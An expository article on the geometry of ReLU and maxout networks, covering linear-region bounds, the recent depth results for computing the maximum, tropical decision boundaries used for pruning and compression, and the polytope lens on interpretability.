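A maxout unit with k affine functions corresponds to a polytope with up to k vertices instead of a segment. Its creases can fork and stop, so counting complete lines no longer gives the exact maximum. Earlier upper bounds came from extending the tie between any two of the k functions to a complete flat boundary, which gives k(k − 1)/2 boundaries per unit. For ten units with three affine functions each and two inputs, this gives 30 lines and an upper bound of 466 regions. The best earlier lower bound for such a layer was 3² = 9.

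Montúfar and colleagues closed this gap. They prove that the maximum for a single layer of m maxout units with d inputs is exactly

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1)(k − 1) + … + C(m, d)(k − 1)ᵈ,

which is 1 + 20 + 180 = 201 in the example. A layer reaches the maximum if each unit has k − 1 parallel creases and different units have creases in different directions. Forked creases therefore never give more regions than parallel ones. With k = 2, the formula reduces to the one for ReLU units.

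The polytopes are essential for the hard part, which is proving that no layer can have more regions. An earlier theorem by Adiprasito and Sanyal limits how many vertices a Minkowski sum can have, given the numbers of vertices of the polytopes being added. Only the upper vertices correspond to regions, so Montúfar and colleagues also had to show that enough vertices are hidden, meaning not upper. When every unit has at least two affine functions and the weights are generic, there are at least C(m − 1, d) hidden vertices. For the three-unit network this bound is C(2, 2) = 1, which matches the one hidden vertex found above.

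They also prove that a sufficiently small generic change to the weights never reduces the number of linear regions. So if a network has the maximum number, almost all networks with sufficiently close weights have it too, but this doesn't mean that training is likely to produce such networks.

### How many layers the maximum needs

The same polytopes have played a larger part in the study of depth. Much of this work is about one function, the maximum of n numbers. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that any continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs can be written as a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 affine functions. Any number of hidden layers that is enough to compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers is therefore enough for every such function.

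One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, so finding the maximum of n numbers in pairwise rounds, as in the previous section's knockout tournament, takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Two hidden layers are necessary for three numbers. A network with one hidden layer bends equally strongly all along each line where its units switch, so it cannot compute max(0, x, y), whose creases are three half-lines that end at the origin.

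Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that a ReLU network needs at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. If so, the number of layers needed to replace a single max-pooling unit would grow logarithmically with its number of inputs.

The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the shape with n vertices that generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron. Because a network computes a difference f − g, it can compute the maximum without building the simplex itself, as long as it can build two polytopes P and Q such that P plus the simplex equals Q.

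### Whole-number weights and the parity of volume

*Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (Haase, Hertrich and Loho, 2023) proved the conjecture for networks with whole-number weights. The polytopes then have only whole-number vertex coordinates, which restricts their volumes.

The Newton polytope of max(0, x, y), for example, is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has area 1 when measured in units of ½. A parallelogram with whole-number corners has a whole number as its ordinary area, so its area in these units is even. Such parallelograms can tile any plane zonotope with whole-number corners, so these zonotopes have even area too.

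Suppose that a network with one hidden layer computed max(0, x, y). Then there would be zonotopes P and Q such that the Minkowski sum of P and the triangle equals Q. This sum splits into a copy of P, some parallelograms and one copy of the triangle. P and the parallelograms have even area and the triangle has area 1, so the sum has odd area. But Q has even area, which is a contradiction.

For deeper networks, Haase and colleagues measure r-dimensional volume in units of 1/r!, so that the standard simplex has volume 1. They show by induction that after k hidden layers every face of dimension 2ᵏ or more has even volume. Minkowski sums preserve this property because the sum splits into pieces, each made from an i-dimensional face of one polytope and a j-dimensional face of the other. Each piece's volume is a multiple of C(i + j, i) times the product of the two faces' volumes. If either face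 has dimension 2ᵏ or more, its volume is even. If both have smaller dimensions but i + j is at least 2ᵏ, the binomial coefficient is even. For example, C(4, 2) = 6 and C(4, 1) = 4.

A convex hull also splits into pieces, each made from two faces. If the faces have dimensions i and j, the piece has dimension i + j + 1, and its volume is a multiple of the product of their volumes. For a piece of dimension 2ᵏ⁺¹ or more, one of the faces must have dimension at least 2ᵏ and hence even volume. Each layer therefore doubles the dimension from which volumes must be even. The simplex for the maximum of 2ᵏ + 1 numbers has dimension 2ᵏ and volume 1, so k hidden layers cannot produce it. With whole-number weights, the maximum of five numbers therefore needs three hidden layers.

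Haase and colleagues point out that this argument does not extend to networks with fractional weights. It shows that an integer network of a certain depth cannot compute the maximum, but it leaves open whether an equally deep one can compute twice the maximum. If one can, halving its output weights gives the maximum. Clearing denominators multiplies the output by a constant, which does not change a classifier's decisions but can change whether an integer network of a given depth can compute the function exactly.

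Averkov, Hojny and Merkert then proved that if a prime p divides none of the denominators of a network's rational weights, the network needs at least ⌈logₚ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers (reported in Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*). The prime can be 3 for decimal fractions, whose denominators have only the prime factors 2 and 5, and for floating-point weights, which are binary fractions. With either kind of weight, a network needs at least three hidden layers to compute the maximum of ten numbers, even in exact arithmetic.

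### The conjecture fails

In *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture for unrestricted weights by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers. They deduced that ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough for the maximum of n ≥ 4 numbers, and ⌈log₃(d − 1)⌉ + 1 for every piecewise linear function of d ≥ 3 inputs. For a function of 784 inputs, this is 8 hidden layers, compared with 10 under the old bound.

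The simplex can be cut into polytopes that are easier to build, and cutting does not require extra depth. If a cut divides a polytope X into A and B, then the Minkowski sum of X and the shared face A ∩ B equals the Minkowski sum of A and B. For example, cutting the segment [0, 2] at 1 gives [0, 2] + {1} = [0, 1] + [1, 2], and both sides are [1, 3]. The function for X is therefore the function for A plus the function for B minus the function for A ∩ B, and a network can compute these three in parallel.

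In January 2026 it was still unknown whether two hidden layers could compute the maximum of six numbers, as Safran (2026) noted in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*. By July, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026) had reached twelve numbers with computer-assisted constructions in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a proof for six numbers that doesn't need a computer.

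### Two hidden layers are enough

In October 2026 Brunck and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can exactly represent every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs. Any ReLU network, however deep, therefore has an equivalent with two hidden layers. The weights can be rational if the function's coefficients are rational.

Their building block is the paramid, a pyramid whose base is a parallelepiped (the generalization of a parallelogram to any dimension). With its tip at the origin, a paramid corresponds to a function of the form

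ReLU(a·x + ReLU(t₁·x) + … + ReLU(tₘ·x)),

which takes two hidden layers and only one unit in the second. The aim is to write the simplex as a combination of paramids and lower-dimensional polytopes. The lower-dimensional polytopes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so repeating the argument eventually deals with them as well.

One of their two proofs enlarges the simplex by a factor of n and cuts it along flat boundaries through its centre. For a triangle, this produces three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. In general it produces n copies of the original simplex, and every other piece is a Minkowski sum of lower-dimensional simplices. Brunck and colleagues then find a collection of paramids, counted with positive and negative signs, that covers each of the n copies with the same weight, (n − 1)! up to sign. The other pieces reduce to lower dimensions, so their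 different weights don't matter. The weighted copies add up to n! times the simplex, up to sign, and dividing by that factor gives the maximum function plus simpler terms.

The factor n! reconciles the result with the parity argument. An integer network of this kind computes a multiple of the maximum, and the final division requires fractions. The bound of Averkov and colleagues shows that two hidden layers can compute the maximum without dividing by the prime p only if n is at most p². Every prime below √n must therefore divide at least one denominator in a two-hidden-layer network that computes the maximum.

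Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, works out how much division is needed to compute the maximum of six or seven numbers. No network with integer weights and two hidden layers computes the maximum of six numbers, but one computes twice the maximum. This is the possibility that Haase and colleagues could not exclude. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple of the maximum that such a network can compute is either two or six. Binary fractions are enough to compute the maximum of seven numbers if that multiple is two, but not if it is six.

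These results are recent preprints, but there is good reason to trust the main theorem. Brunck and colleagues give two different proofs that the maximum needs only two hidden layers. They also provide a version of the proof described here in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Claude, a language model, generated the Lean version, and Brunck and colleagues checked that it stated the right theorem. They also mention two concurrent proofs by other researchers. One of these, in Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026), is not fully independent, since Zimmermann says their work inspired his.

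### The cost of fewer layers

Zimmermann's construction, the Caterpillar Net, shows what such a network looks like. For four numbers, one of its building blocks is equivalent to

max(d, max(a, b) + max(b, c) − b).

This is the maximum of a, b, c and d unless b is smaller than both a and c. In that case, the second entry becomes a + c − b, which is greater than both a and c. The network combines many such units, with the numbers in different orders, so that their errors cancel.

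The number of units grows very quickly. Pairwise rounds need three ReLU units to take the maximum of two numbers and two to carry a leftover number to the next round. The table compares pairwise rounds with the Caterpillar Net, using the widths in Zimmermann's theorem.

| Numbers | Pairwise rounds | Caterpillar Net |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 hidden layers, 8 units | 2 hidden layers, 12 units |
| 5 | 3 hidden layers, 16 units | 2 hidden layers, 9,718 units |
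| 10 | 4 hidden layers, 31 units | 2 hidden layers, about 1.25 trillion units |

Safran proves that for any fixed number of hidden layers, two or more, the width must grow faster than linearly in n. This lower bound is far below the width of the Caterpillar Net, so better constructions may exist, and how much larger a shallow network must be than a deep one remains open.

Lower bounds for two restricted kinds of network show that the shallow networks depend on cancellation. Brunck and colleagues cite a proof by Valerdi that the original conjecture holds for input-convex networks, in which every unit computes a convex function and later layers cannot subtract. They also cite Grillo, Hertrich and Loho, who show that the required depth grows at least in proportion to log log n when units may bend only where two of the n inputs are equal. For large enough n, a network with two hidden layers must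 therefore have units that bend elsewhere, and these bends must cancel in the output. In the building block above, for example, the outer maximum can switch where d = a + c − b, although the maximum of the four numbers does not bend there.

A deep network and its two-layer equivalent have the same linear regions and the same affine function on each, so that description doesn't show whether the network reached its answer in a few pairwise comparisons or by cancelling errors among a trillion units. To tell the two apart, an interpretability researcher has to look at the hidden units as well as the function.

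### Representation and training

These theorems concern what networks can represent, not what training produces. The region bounds give the maximum over all possible weights. The depth theorems state whether suitable weights exist, and they involve no data, loss function or training procedure. Haase and colleagues themselves call whole-number weights implausible for networks trained by gradient descent.

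The depth theorems also require the network to equal the target function exactly at every input. If a small error is acceptable, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A trained network only has to do well on its data, so even a proof that some function needs three hidden layers would not show that a network with two must fail at the task.

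## Decision boundaries and their use in pruning and compression

A two-class network with a single output assigns a label by comparing that output with a threshold. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the output equals the threshold. This boundary is the same for every pair of tropical polynomials f and g that represents the network. Several groups have described it with tropical geometry, and some have used the description to remove units while changing few of the network's labels.

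### The boundary inside a tropical hypersurface

Suppose the network equals f − g and the threshold is c. On the boundary, f = g + c, so the largest term of f ties with the largest term of g + c. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the boundary lies in the tropical hypersurface of max(f, g + c).

For the three-unit network with threshold 1/2, f = max(0, x, y, x + y) and g + 1/2 = max(1/2, x + y − 1/2). Two of these six terms, 0 and x + y − 1/2, are never the largest, which leaves

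max(1/2, x, y, x + y).

The hypersurface of this polynomial has five pieces.

| Tied terms | Where they tie | On the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and x | the ray x = 1/2, y ≤ 0 | yes |
| 1/2 and x + y | the segment from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2) | yes |
| 1/2 and y | the ray y = 1/2, x ≤ 0 | yes |
| x and x + y | the ray y = 0, x ≥ 1/2 | only its endpoint |
| y and x + y | the ray x = 0, y ≥ 1/2 | only its endpoint |

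On the last two rays, two terms of f tie. At (2, 0), for example, the network outputs 1, well above the threshold, and the inputs on both sides of the ray belong to the same class. The hypersurface is usually larger than the boundary because it also contains ties between two terms of f or two terms of g.

Brandenburg and colleagues show how to identify the decision boundary of a binary classifier exactly. They label each vertex of the dual subdivision with a plus if its term comes from f and a minus if it comes from g + c. The boundary consists of the pieces that correspond to edges whose endpoints have opposite signs. In the example, the dual subdivision is the unit square, cut along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Only the vertex (0, 0), which represents the term 1/2, has a minus. The three edges that meet there give the three pieces of the boundary, and the other two edges give the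 extra rays.

The labels are necessary because classifiers with different boundaries can share a hypersurface. The network y + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), again with threshold 1/2, has f = max(y, x + y) and g + 1/2 = max(1/2, x). These are the same four terms as before, but x is now labeled minus. The boundary still follows the ray y = 1/2 and the segment, but from (1/2, 0) it continues right along the x-axis instead of turning down.

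The containment also requires the tied terms to be different, a condition that Zhang and colleagues leave out. With threshold 0, the three-unit network's output equals the threshold on the whole quadrant where neither x nor y is positive, since f and g are both 0 there. But the hypersurface of max(f, g) consists only of the two axes, so it does not contain the quadrant. This happens only when the output equals the threshold throughout a linear region, so it affects only finitely many thresholds.

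Zhang and colleagues also bound the number of connected areas that each class can occupy. The inputs where a given term of f exceeds g + c form a convex set, because g is convex. The inputs above the threshold are the union of these sets, so they form at most as many connected areas as f has linear regions. Similarly, the inputs below the threshold form at most as many connected areas as g has linear regions. For the three-unit network, the bounds are four and two, but each class occupies only one connected area.

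### Two zonotopes for one hidden layer

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, apply this to a network with one hidden layer and a score for each of two classes. Write the scores as H₁ − Q₁ and H₂ − Q₂, where all four are tropical polynomials. The scores are equal when H₁ + Q₂ = H₂ + Q₁, so the relevant hypersurface is that of

R = max(H₁ + Q₂, H₂ + Q₁).

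With one hidden layer, the Newton polytope of each sum is a zonotope (a Minkowski sum of line segments). The Newton polytope of R is therefore the convex hull of two zonotopes. If the network has no biases, this polytope is the whole dual subdivision, and each piece of the hypersurface is perpendicular to an edge of the polytope.

The segments come directly from the weights. Consider a hidden unit with input weight vector a and output weights b₁ and b₂. Up to a shift that both zonotopes share, it contributes the segment from 0 to pa to one and the segment from 0 to qa to the other, where

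p = max(b₁, 0) + max(−b₂, 0), q = max(b₂, 0) + max(−b₁, 0).

The number p measures how strongly the unit raises the score of class 1 or lowers that of class 2, and q measures the reverse. A unit with input weights (1, 2) and output weights 3 for class 1 and −1 for class 2 has p = 4 and q = 0, so it contributes a segment from (0, 0) to (4, 8) to the first zonotope and nothing to the second.

Biases add a height to each segment, as in the lifted polytopes of the previous section. The three-unit network fits this scheme if class 1 has the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) and class 2 has the score ReLU(x + y − 1) + 1/2. The zonotopes are then the unit square and its diagonal when seen from above.

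In their proof, Alfarra and colleagues write the hypersurface of R as the union of the boundary and the complete hypersurfaces of the two sums. That union is too large. In the example, it would include the line x + y = 1, where g bends. But f is at least 1 on that line and g + 1/2 is only 1/2, so the maximum doesn't bend there. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem, which only requires the hypersurface to contain the boundary.

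The polytope can also contain segments that don't affect the decision. A unit with output weights 5 and 5 raises both scores equally, so it never changes which is larger. But it has p = q = 5, so it adds the same segment to both zonotopes. The decision depends only on p − q, which always equals b₁ − b₂.

### The lottery-ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy. To find one, they train the network, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again.

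Alfarra and colleagues tested this on a network with 2 inputs, 40 hidden units and 2 outputs. After deleting weights, they retrained the network from its original starting values or from new random ones. The new values came from either the Xavier scheme, which scales them to the size of the layer, or a Gaussian with variance 1 or 0.1. They plotted the polytope of R at several levels of pruning. Its orientation stayed close to the unpruned network's when they reused the original values, and changed much more with each of the other initializations. They take this as a sign that the original values preserve the decision boundary, but give no theoretical reason for it.

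This evidence is weak because the comparison is visual, and with two inputs one can plot the boundary itself. Retraining from the same values may also lead the hidden units back to similar input weights, which would give similar polytopes whether or not the boundary depends on those units.

Alfarra and colleagues also test whether the polytopes of H₁, Q₁, H₂ and Q₂ would have worked as well as the polytope of R. They write in the text that these four polytopes changed greatly under pruning although the decision boundary barely moved. In the caption of the accompanying figure, they write the opposite, that the four changed far less than the polytope of R.

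### Pruning as a rule about weights

To prune a network, Alfarra and colleagues look for new weights that keep both zonotopes nearly the same but use fewer segments. Let G₁ be the matrix with one row pa for each hidden unit, and G₂ the matrix with rows qa. With tildes for the pruned network, they minimize

½(‖G̃₁ − G₁‖² + ‖G̃₂ − G₂‖²) + λ₁·S(G̃₁) + λ₂·S(G̃₂),

where S adds up the lengths of a matrix's rows. The squared terms keep the zonotopes close to the originals, and the penalties push whole rows to zero. A unit whose rows are zero in both matrices can be removed. Because the objective compares the two zonotopes separately, it keeps track of which class each segment belongs to.

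For a single unit, the minimization can be done by hand. Suppose that the output weights are fixed and that q = 0. The best new input weight vector then points in the same direction as a but is shorter, and it is zero exactly when

p‖a‖ ≤ λ₁.

The unit is therefore kept if the length of its input weights times its output weight is large enough. Alfarra and colleagues' published update formula has different constants, but it also only rescales a by an amount that depends on p, q and ‖a‖. They run a single round of updates, alternating between input and output weights. Their method is thus close to ordinary pruning by weight size, and one could apply the same rule without reference to polytopes.

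The rule also has the same weakness as the polytope. With equal penalties, a unit with output weights 5 and 5 is as hard to remove as one with the same input weights and output weights 5 and 0, even though removing the first would not change any label.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Alfarra and colleagues apply the method block by block, from input to output, where each block is an affine map, a ReLU layer and another affine map. They call this a greedy heuristic. In every block but the last, the outputs feed further hidden units and are not class scores, so the zonotopes don't describe a decision boundary.

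The pruning heuristic was tested on the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16, using street-view house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. All three baselines delete weights by size, compared across a whole layer, separately for each unit, or relative to the spread of each unit's weights. Each method is scored by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of weights removed.

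| Network | Data | Accuracy before pruning | Area under the curve, against the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SVHN | 92% | 3% better |
| AlexNet | CIFAR10 | 74% | 3% better |
| AlexNet | CIFAR100 | 43% | 2% better |
| VGG16 | SVHN | 92% | similar |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 92% | similar |
| VGG16 | CIFAR100 | 70% | slightly worse |

Alfarra and colleagues report that they could remove about 90% of the weights in the fully connected layers with little loss of accuracy. They chose these layers because they usually take up the most memory, as they do in the original VGG16. In their version, however, they shrank the fully connected layers to at most 512 units to suit the small images. Two 512-by-512 matrices hold about half a million weights, against roughly 14.7 million in the convolutional layers, so removing 90% of the fully connected weights makes the whole network only about 3% smaller.

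On handwritten digits, the method outperformed an earlier tropical one by Smyrnis and Maragos, which approximates the Newton polytopes directly. With half of the neurons left in LeNet, a small network, accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 95.5% for the earlier method. With a tenth left, it was 98.0% compared with 92.8%. Alfarra and colleagues say they aim to offer a new geometric perspective, not to beat the best pruning methods.

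They use the same segments to look for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change the predicted label. By ordinary linear algebra, adding a vector η to an input x₀ has the same effect as adding a matrix ξ to the first layer's weights A if Aη = ξx₀. They search for both changes together and penalize changes to the zonotopes' segments. The search changed the predicted labels of handwritten digits, in some cases without changing any pixel by more than a tenth of its range.

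### Compression with an error bound

A different approach starts from how much the network's output changes when a simpler polytope replaces the original. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the smallest δ such that every point of each set lies within δ of some point of the other. The value of a tropical polynomial at x is the largest inner product of (x, 1) with a point of its lifted polytope. If one polytope replaces another at distance δ, every point has a replacement at most δ away, so the value changes by at most

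δ·√(‖x‖² + 1).

For a network f − g, the distances for f and g add up. If no score changes by more than E, every input whose highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 2E keeps its label, so only inputs near the decision boundary can change label.

For example, the network ReLU(x + 0.1y) + ReLU(x − 0.1y) has two hidden units with nearly parallel weights. Its zonotope is a thin rhombus with corners (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (2, 0) and (1, −0.1). Merging the units into ReLU(2x) replaces the rhombus with its long diagonal. The Hausdorff distance between the rhombus and the diagonal is 0.1, and the output changes by at most 0.1·|y|.

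In *Neural Network Approximation based on Hausdorff Distance of Tropical Zonotopes* (2022), Misiakos, Smyrnis and colleagues based a compression method on a bound of this kind. They prove the bound for networks with one hidden layer, and use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group similar units in the fully connected parts of deeper networks. They measure distance only between the vertices of the polytopes. In the example, this gives about 1.005 instead of 0.1, because the corner (1, 0.1) is far from both ends of the diagonal, though close to its middle.

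Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2024), in *TropNNC*, replace this with the standard Hausdorff distance, which is never larger. They describe the result as the tightest known bound for compression, and they extend the method to convolutional layers. The method needs only the network's weights, not training data. However, because the bound covers all inputs of a given size, it gives as much weight to inputs that never occur as to real images.

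One could also minimize the Hausdorff distance directly instead of clustering. *On Finding the Closest Zonotope to a Polytope in Hausdorff Distance* (2024) gives an iterative algorithm that adjusts a zonotope with a fixed number of segments to reduce its distance from a given polytope, and names pruning ReLU networks as one motivation.

Fotopoulos and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, CIFAR images and ImageNet photographs, and report that it matches ThiNet and CUP, two strong non-tropical methods. ThiNet dates from 2017 and CUP from 2019, so matching them does not show that the method was competitive with the best compression methods of 2024. CUP also groups similar filters (the units of a convolutional layer) by their weights, but without tropical geometry. Fotopoulos and colleagues relate their method to two standard tools, the singular value decomposition and spectral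 clustering.

For two units, even the error bound has an elementary proof. ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) equals ReLU(u + v) when u and v have the same sign, and otherwise exceeds it by the smaller of |u| and |v|. The zonotope is more useful when many units change at once. For a plain sum of ReLU units without biases, the largest error over all inputs of length 1 is exactly the Hausdorff distance between the old and new zonotopes, however many units were merged. This equality is an old fact about convex sets that the tropical form lets us apply to a network. For a difference f − g, the sum of the two distances is only an upper bound on the largest error, since the errors in f and g can cancel.

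### Cones of classifiers

Brandenburg and colleagues fix a set of labelled data points and vary the classifier, whereas the discussion so far has fixed the classifier and varied the input. They allow n terms in f and m terms in g and treat all the slopes and constants as free parameters. With d input variables, the parameter space has (n + m)(d + 1) dimensions.

Requiring one of the n + m terms, a + s·p, to be at least as large as another at a data point p is a linear condition on the terms' constants a and slope vectors s. The parameters that give every data point a specified largest term therefore form a convex cone. These cones fit together face to face, and they form the classification fan when the terms of f and g are assigned to opposite classes. Labels do not change inside a full-dimensional cone, so the number of misclassified points, called the 0/1 loss, is constant there.

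The tropical form is hard to replace here because the same conditions, written in terms of a deep network's weights, involve products of weights from different layers. The sets they define are then generally not cones with flat sides.

If a flat boundary can separate the classes, the linear classifiers that make no errors form a single convex cone. Brandenburg and colleagues show that any other linear classifier can then reach this cone without ever increasing its number of errors. Both properties can fail for classifiers with more terms.

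Their simplest example has two positive points, (0, 0) and (3, 3), with two negative points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), between them, and f and g have two terms each. The perfect solutions form eight cones in two separate groups. The same term of f cannot be the largest at both outer points, because it would then also be the largest at the inner points. One term must therefore be the largest at (0, 0) and the other at (3, 3), and they cannot swap without passing through a classifier that misclassifies at least one of the four points or leaves it undecided. However, the two groups contain the same functions with the names of the terms swapped, so the separation does not hinder the search for a good classifier.

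A second, more serious example has nine points in the plane. Brandenburg and colleagues found by computer that the perfect solutions form 16 cones in eight groups, and the solutions with one error form 304 cones in 28 groups. One of these 28 groups contains 20 cones and shares no wall with any perfect solution. Someone who starts there and changes the parameters gradually has to go through at least two errors before reaching zero. The 0/1 loss therefore has local minima that are not global, even though a perfect classifier with the same number of terms exists.

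It is unclear how much this matters for training. Networks of a given size correspond to only part of the parameter space, and changing one weight usually moves many terms at once, so a local minimum for the terms need not be one for the weights. There can also be far more than two terms. For a single hidden layer of 40 units, the general construction of Brandenburg and colleagues allows up to 2⁴⁰ terms in g and twice as many in f. Gradient descent also cannot use the 0/1 loss, because that loss is flat inside each cone, so it minimizes a smoother measure of error whose local minima may lie elsewhere.

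## Linear regions as units of interpretation

A decision boundary shows which answers a network gives. Interpretability researchers also want to explain how the network reaches those answers, so they have to choose what to describe, such as single units or combinations of units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes describing groups of neighbouring activation regions. It calls the regions polytopes and their activation patterns spline codes.

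### Neurons and directions

Their argument begins with single units. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, reacts most strongly to dog noses and metal poles. Another in GPT-2 Medium, a language model, reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and units with a single meaning monosemantic. We can't tell which of a polysemantic unit's meanings applies just from knowing that the unit is on.

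Many researchers therefore describe activations by directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. On this view, it represents one feature of the input, such as fur, and the size of the activation along it measures how strongly that feature is present. Orthogonal directions don't interfere with each other, but a layer with n units has only n of them. A network that represents more features than that has to use overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) call superposition. Each feature then causes a weak false signal along the directions that overlap with its own. ReLU units can remove these signals because they output zero when their input is below a threshold. Black and colleagues conclude that this nonlinearity helps keep features apart, and that a list of directions leaves it out.

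They also show that the meaning of an activation vector's direction can change with the vector's length. In a network that is linear throughout, multiplying a layer's activations by a positive number multiplies every class score by the same number, so the label stays the same. But when they scaled up a hidden layer's activations in InceptionV1 for a picture of a cougar, the network labelled the picture a cheetah.

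The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) behaves similarly if we take the (x, y) plane as the activation space. From the origin along the direction (1, 1), the output rises until the point (½, ½) and then stays at 1. Increasing x alone raises the output at (0.2, 0.2), leaves it unchanged at (1, 1) and lowers it at (−1, 3), so no single statement about the effect of x is true everywhere.

The dependence on length comes from the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the activations by a positive number multiplies all later preactivations by that number, so no unit switches on or off. In language models, layer normalization also weakens the dependence, because it rescales the activation vector to a roughly fixed length before each block uses it. A reader objected in the online discussion of the paper that this should push training towards meaningful directions and away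 from meaningful regions. Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, agreed that this seemed reasonable but didn't know how strong the push is. He added that if every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are unbounded and are essentially directions, but each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere.

### From one region to a group

The network is affine inside each activation region, so a direction has the same effect at every point there, and the direction-based and region-based descriptions agree. But a list of directions is meant to hold throughout the activation space, while the region-based description allows a separate list for each region.

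An exact description can still be hard to understand. Black and colleagues study a late layer of InceptionV1 whose activation space has 40,768 dimensions. The network outputs 1,000 class scores, so the affine map on a single region has about 41 million entries. There are also far too many regions to describe one by one, and the exact shape of any one of them may be mostly noise. Black and colleagues therefore propose a group of nearby regions with similar affine maps as the basic unit of meaning, and suggest that we might call such a group a feature.

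The proposal assumes that nearby regions have similar affine maps. Two regions that share a boundary usually differ in the state of one unit, so most of the computation is the same on both sides. The Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of units whose states differ. Black and colleagues infer that this distance tracks the expected difference between the affine maps, provided no unit has unusually large weights.

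Asked how to measure that difference, Sharkey suggested the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the two matrices. He was unsure about it because a single unit with very large weights can make the norm arbitrarily large. In the three-unit network, crossing x = 0 changes the slopes by (1, 0), which has norm 1. Crossing x + y = 1 changes them by (−1, −1), which has norm 1.4. If the third unit's output weight were −100 instead of −1, the second norm would be 141, but the Hamming distance would still be 1.

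The Hamming distance between two activation patterns can also exaggerate the difference between their affine maps. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both units change state at x = 0, but the function equals x on both sides. A cluster of similar patterns need not be a cluster of similar maps.

### Clusters of activation patterns

Black and colleagues predicted that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several groups of regions, each with one meaning. They looked for such groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters points in dense areas. In InceptionV1, they clustered the activation vectors at one fixed position in each image. In GPT-2 Small, they used the 3,072 hidden units of a feedforward block and took six tokens (words or pieces of words) from each 1,024-token sequence. For this model they clustered both the activation vectors and the activation patterns, comparing the patterns by Hamming distance.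 Srivastava and colleagues had already clustered the activation patterns of a small digit classifier in 2015.

They report that most clusters of activation vectors had a single meaning. In InceptionV1 some clusters contained particular kinds of animal, and in GPT-2 some contained DNA strings or particular emotional states. Clusters of patterns gave similar results. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and clusters in later layers contained decimal points, spans of time, or words for groups of patients in medical trials. For one cluster they were unsure whether the common element was a following comma or a type of pronoun. They give examples but don't report how many clusters had a single meaning or compare the results with those from an untrained network.

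Nearby activations should often have similar meanings whatever the right unit of description is, because the rest of the network processes them similarly. Black and colleagues themselves note that this is why nearest-neighbour search works. A more demanding test would project the activations onto one polysemantic direction and check whether the projected values form separate clusters, each with one meaning. Sharkey confirmed that Black and colleagues had clustered the whole vectors instead.

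Another of their experiments supports using directions as units. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates activations as sums of a fixed number of non-negative directions, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. They compared these directions with the clusters of patterns. The directions were largely monosemantic, as were those found by the same procedure in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues conclude that both models use directions to some extent. The comparison could not have revealed a direction whose meaning changes with length, because a pattern taken from one layer contains only the signs of that layer's preactivations, which stay the same when all the preactivations are multiplied by a positive number. Patterns spanning several layers, which they used for some of the other clusters, don't have this limitation.

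### Soft patterns

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is smooth, so the model has no exact activation regions. In their experiments, Black and colleagues recorded only whether each unit was above or below its threshold. In an appendix, they describe a more faithful treatment by Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), who replace each unit's 0 or 1 with a probability. The output is an average of the affine functions for "on" and "off", weighted by that probability.

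GELU multiplies the preactivation u by Φ(u), the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. We can therefore write it as

GELU(u) = Φ(u)·u + (1 − Φ(u))·0,

and Φ(u) is the unit's entry in the soft pattern. A preactivation of 1 gives the entry 0.84, and a preactivation of −1 gives 0.16. The entries for 0.1 and −0.1 are 0.54 and 0.46, which are almost equal, but the hard pattern turns them into 1 and 0.

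Soft patterns keep the information that rounding loses, but two different inputs rarely have exactly the same soft pattern, so these patterns don't divide the space into regions on which the model is affine. Black and colleagues discuss soft patterns only in theory, and their GPT-2 experiments use rounded patterns.

### How clusters combine

Suppose one cluster is for dogs on beaches and another is for dogs in snow. We would like to separate "dog" from "beach" so that we can recognize a cat on a beach as a new combination of familiar parts. With directions, we can in principle do this by adding the direction for "beach" to the direction for "cat". Clustering, however, puts each activation in at most one cluster, so ten independent yes-or-no features could require 1,024 clusters. Black and colleagues acknowledge this and compare clustering to a list of directions of which only one can be active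 at a time.

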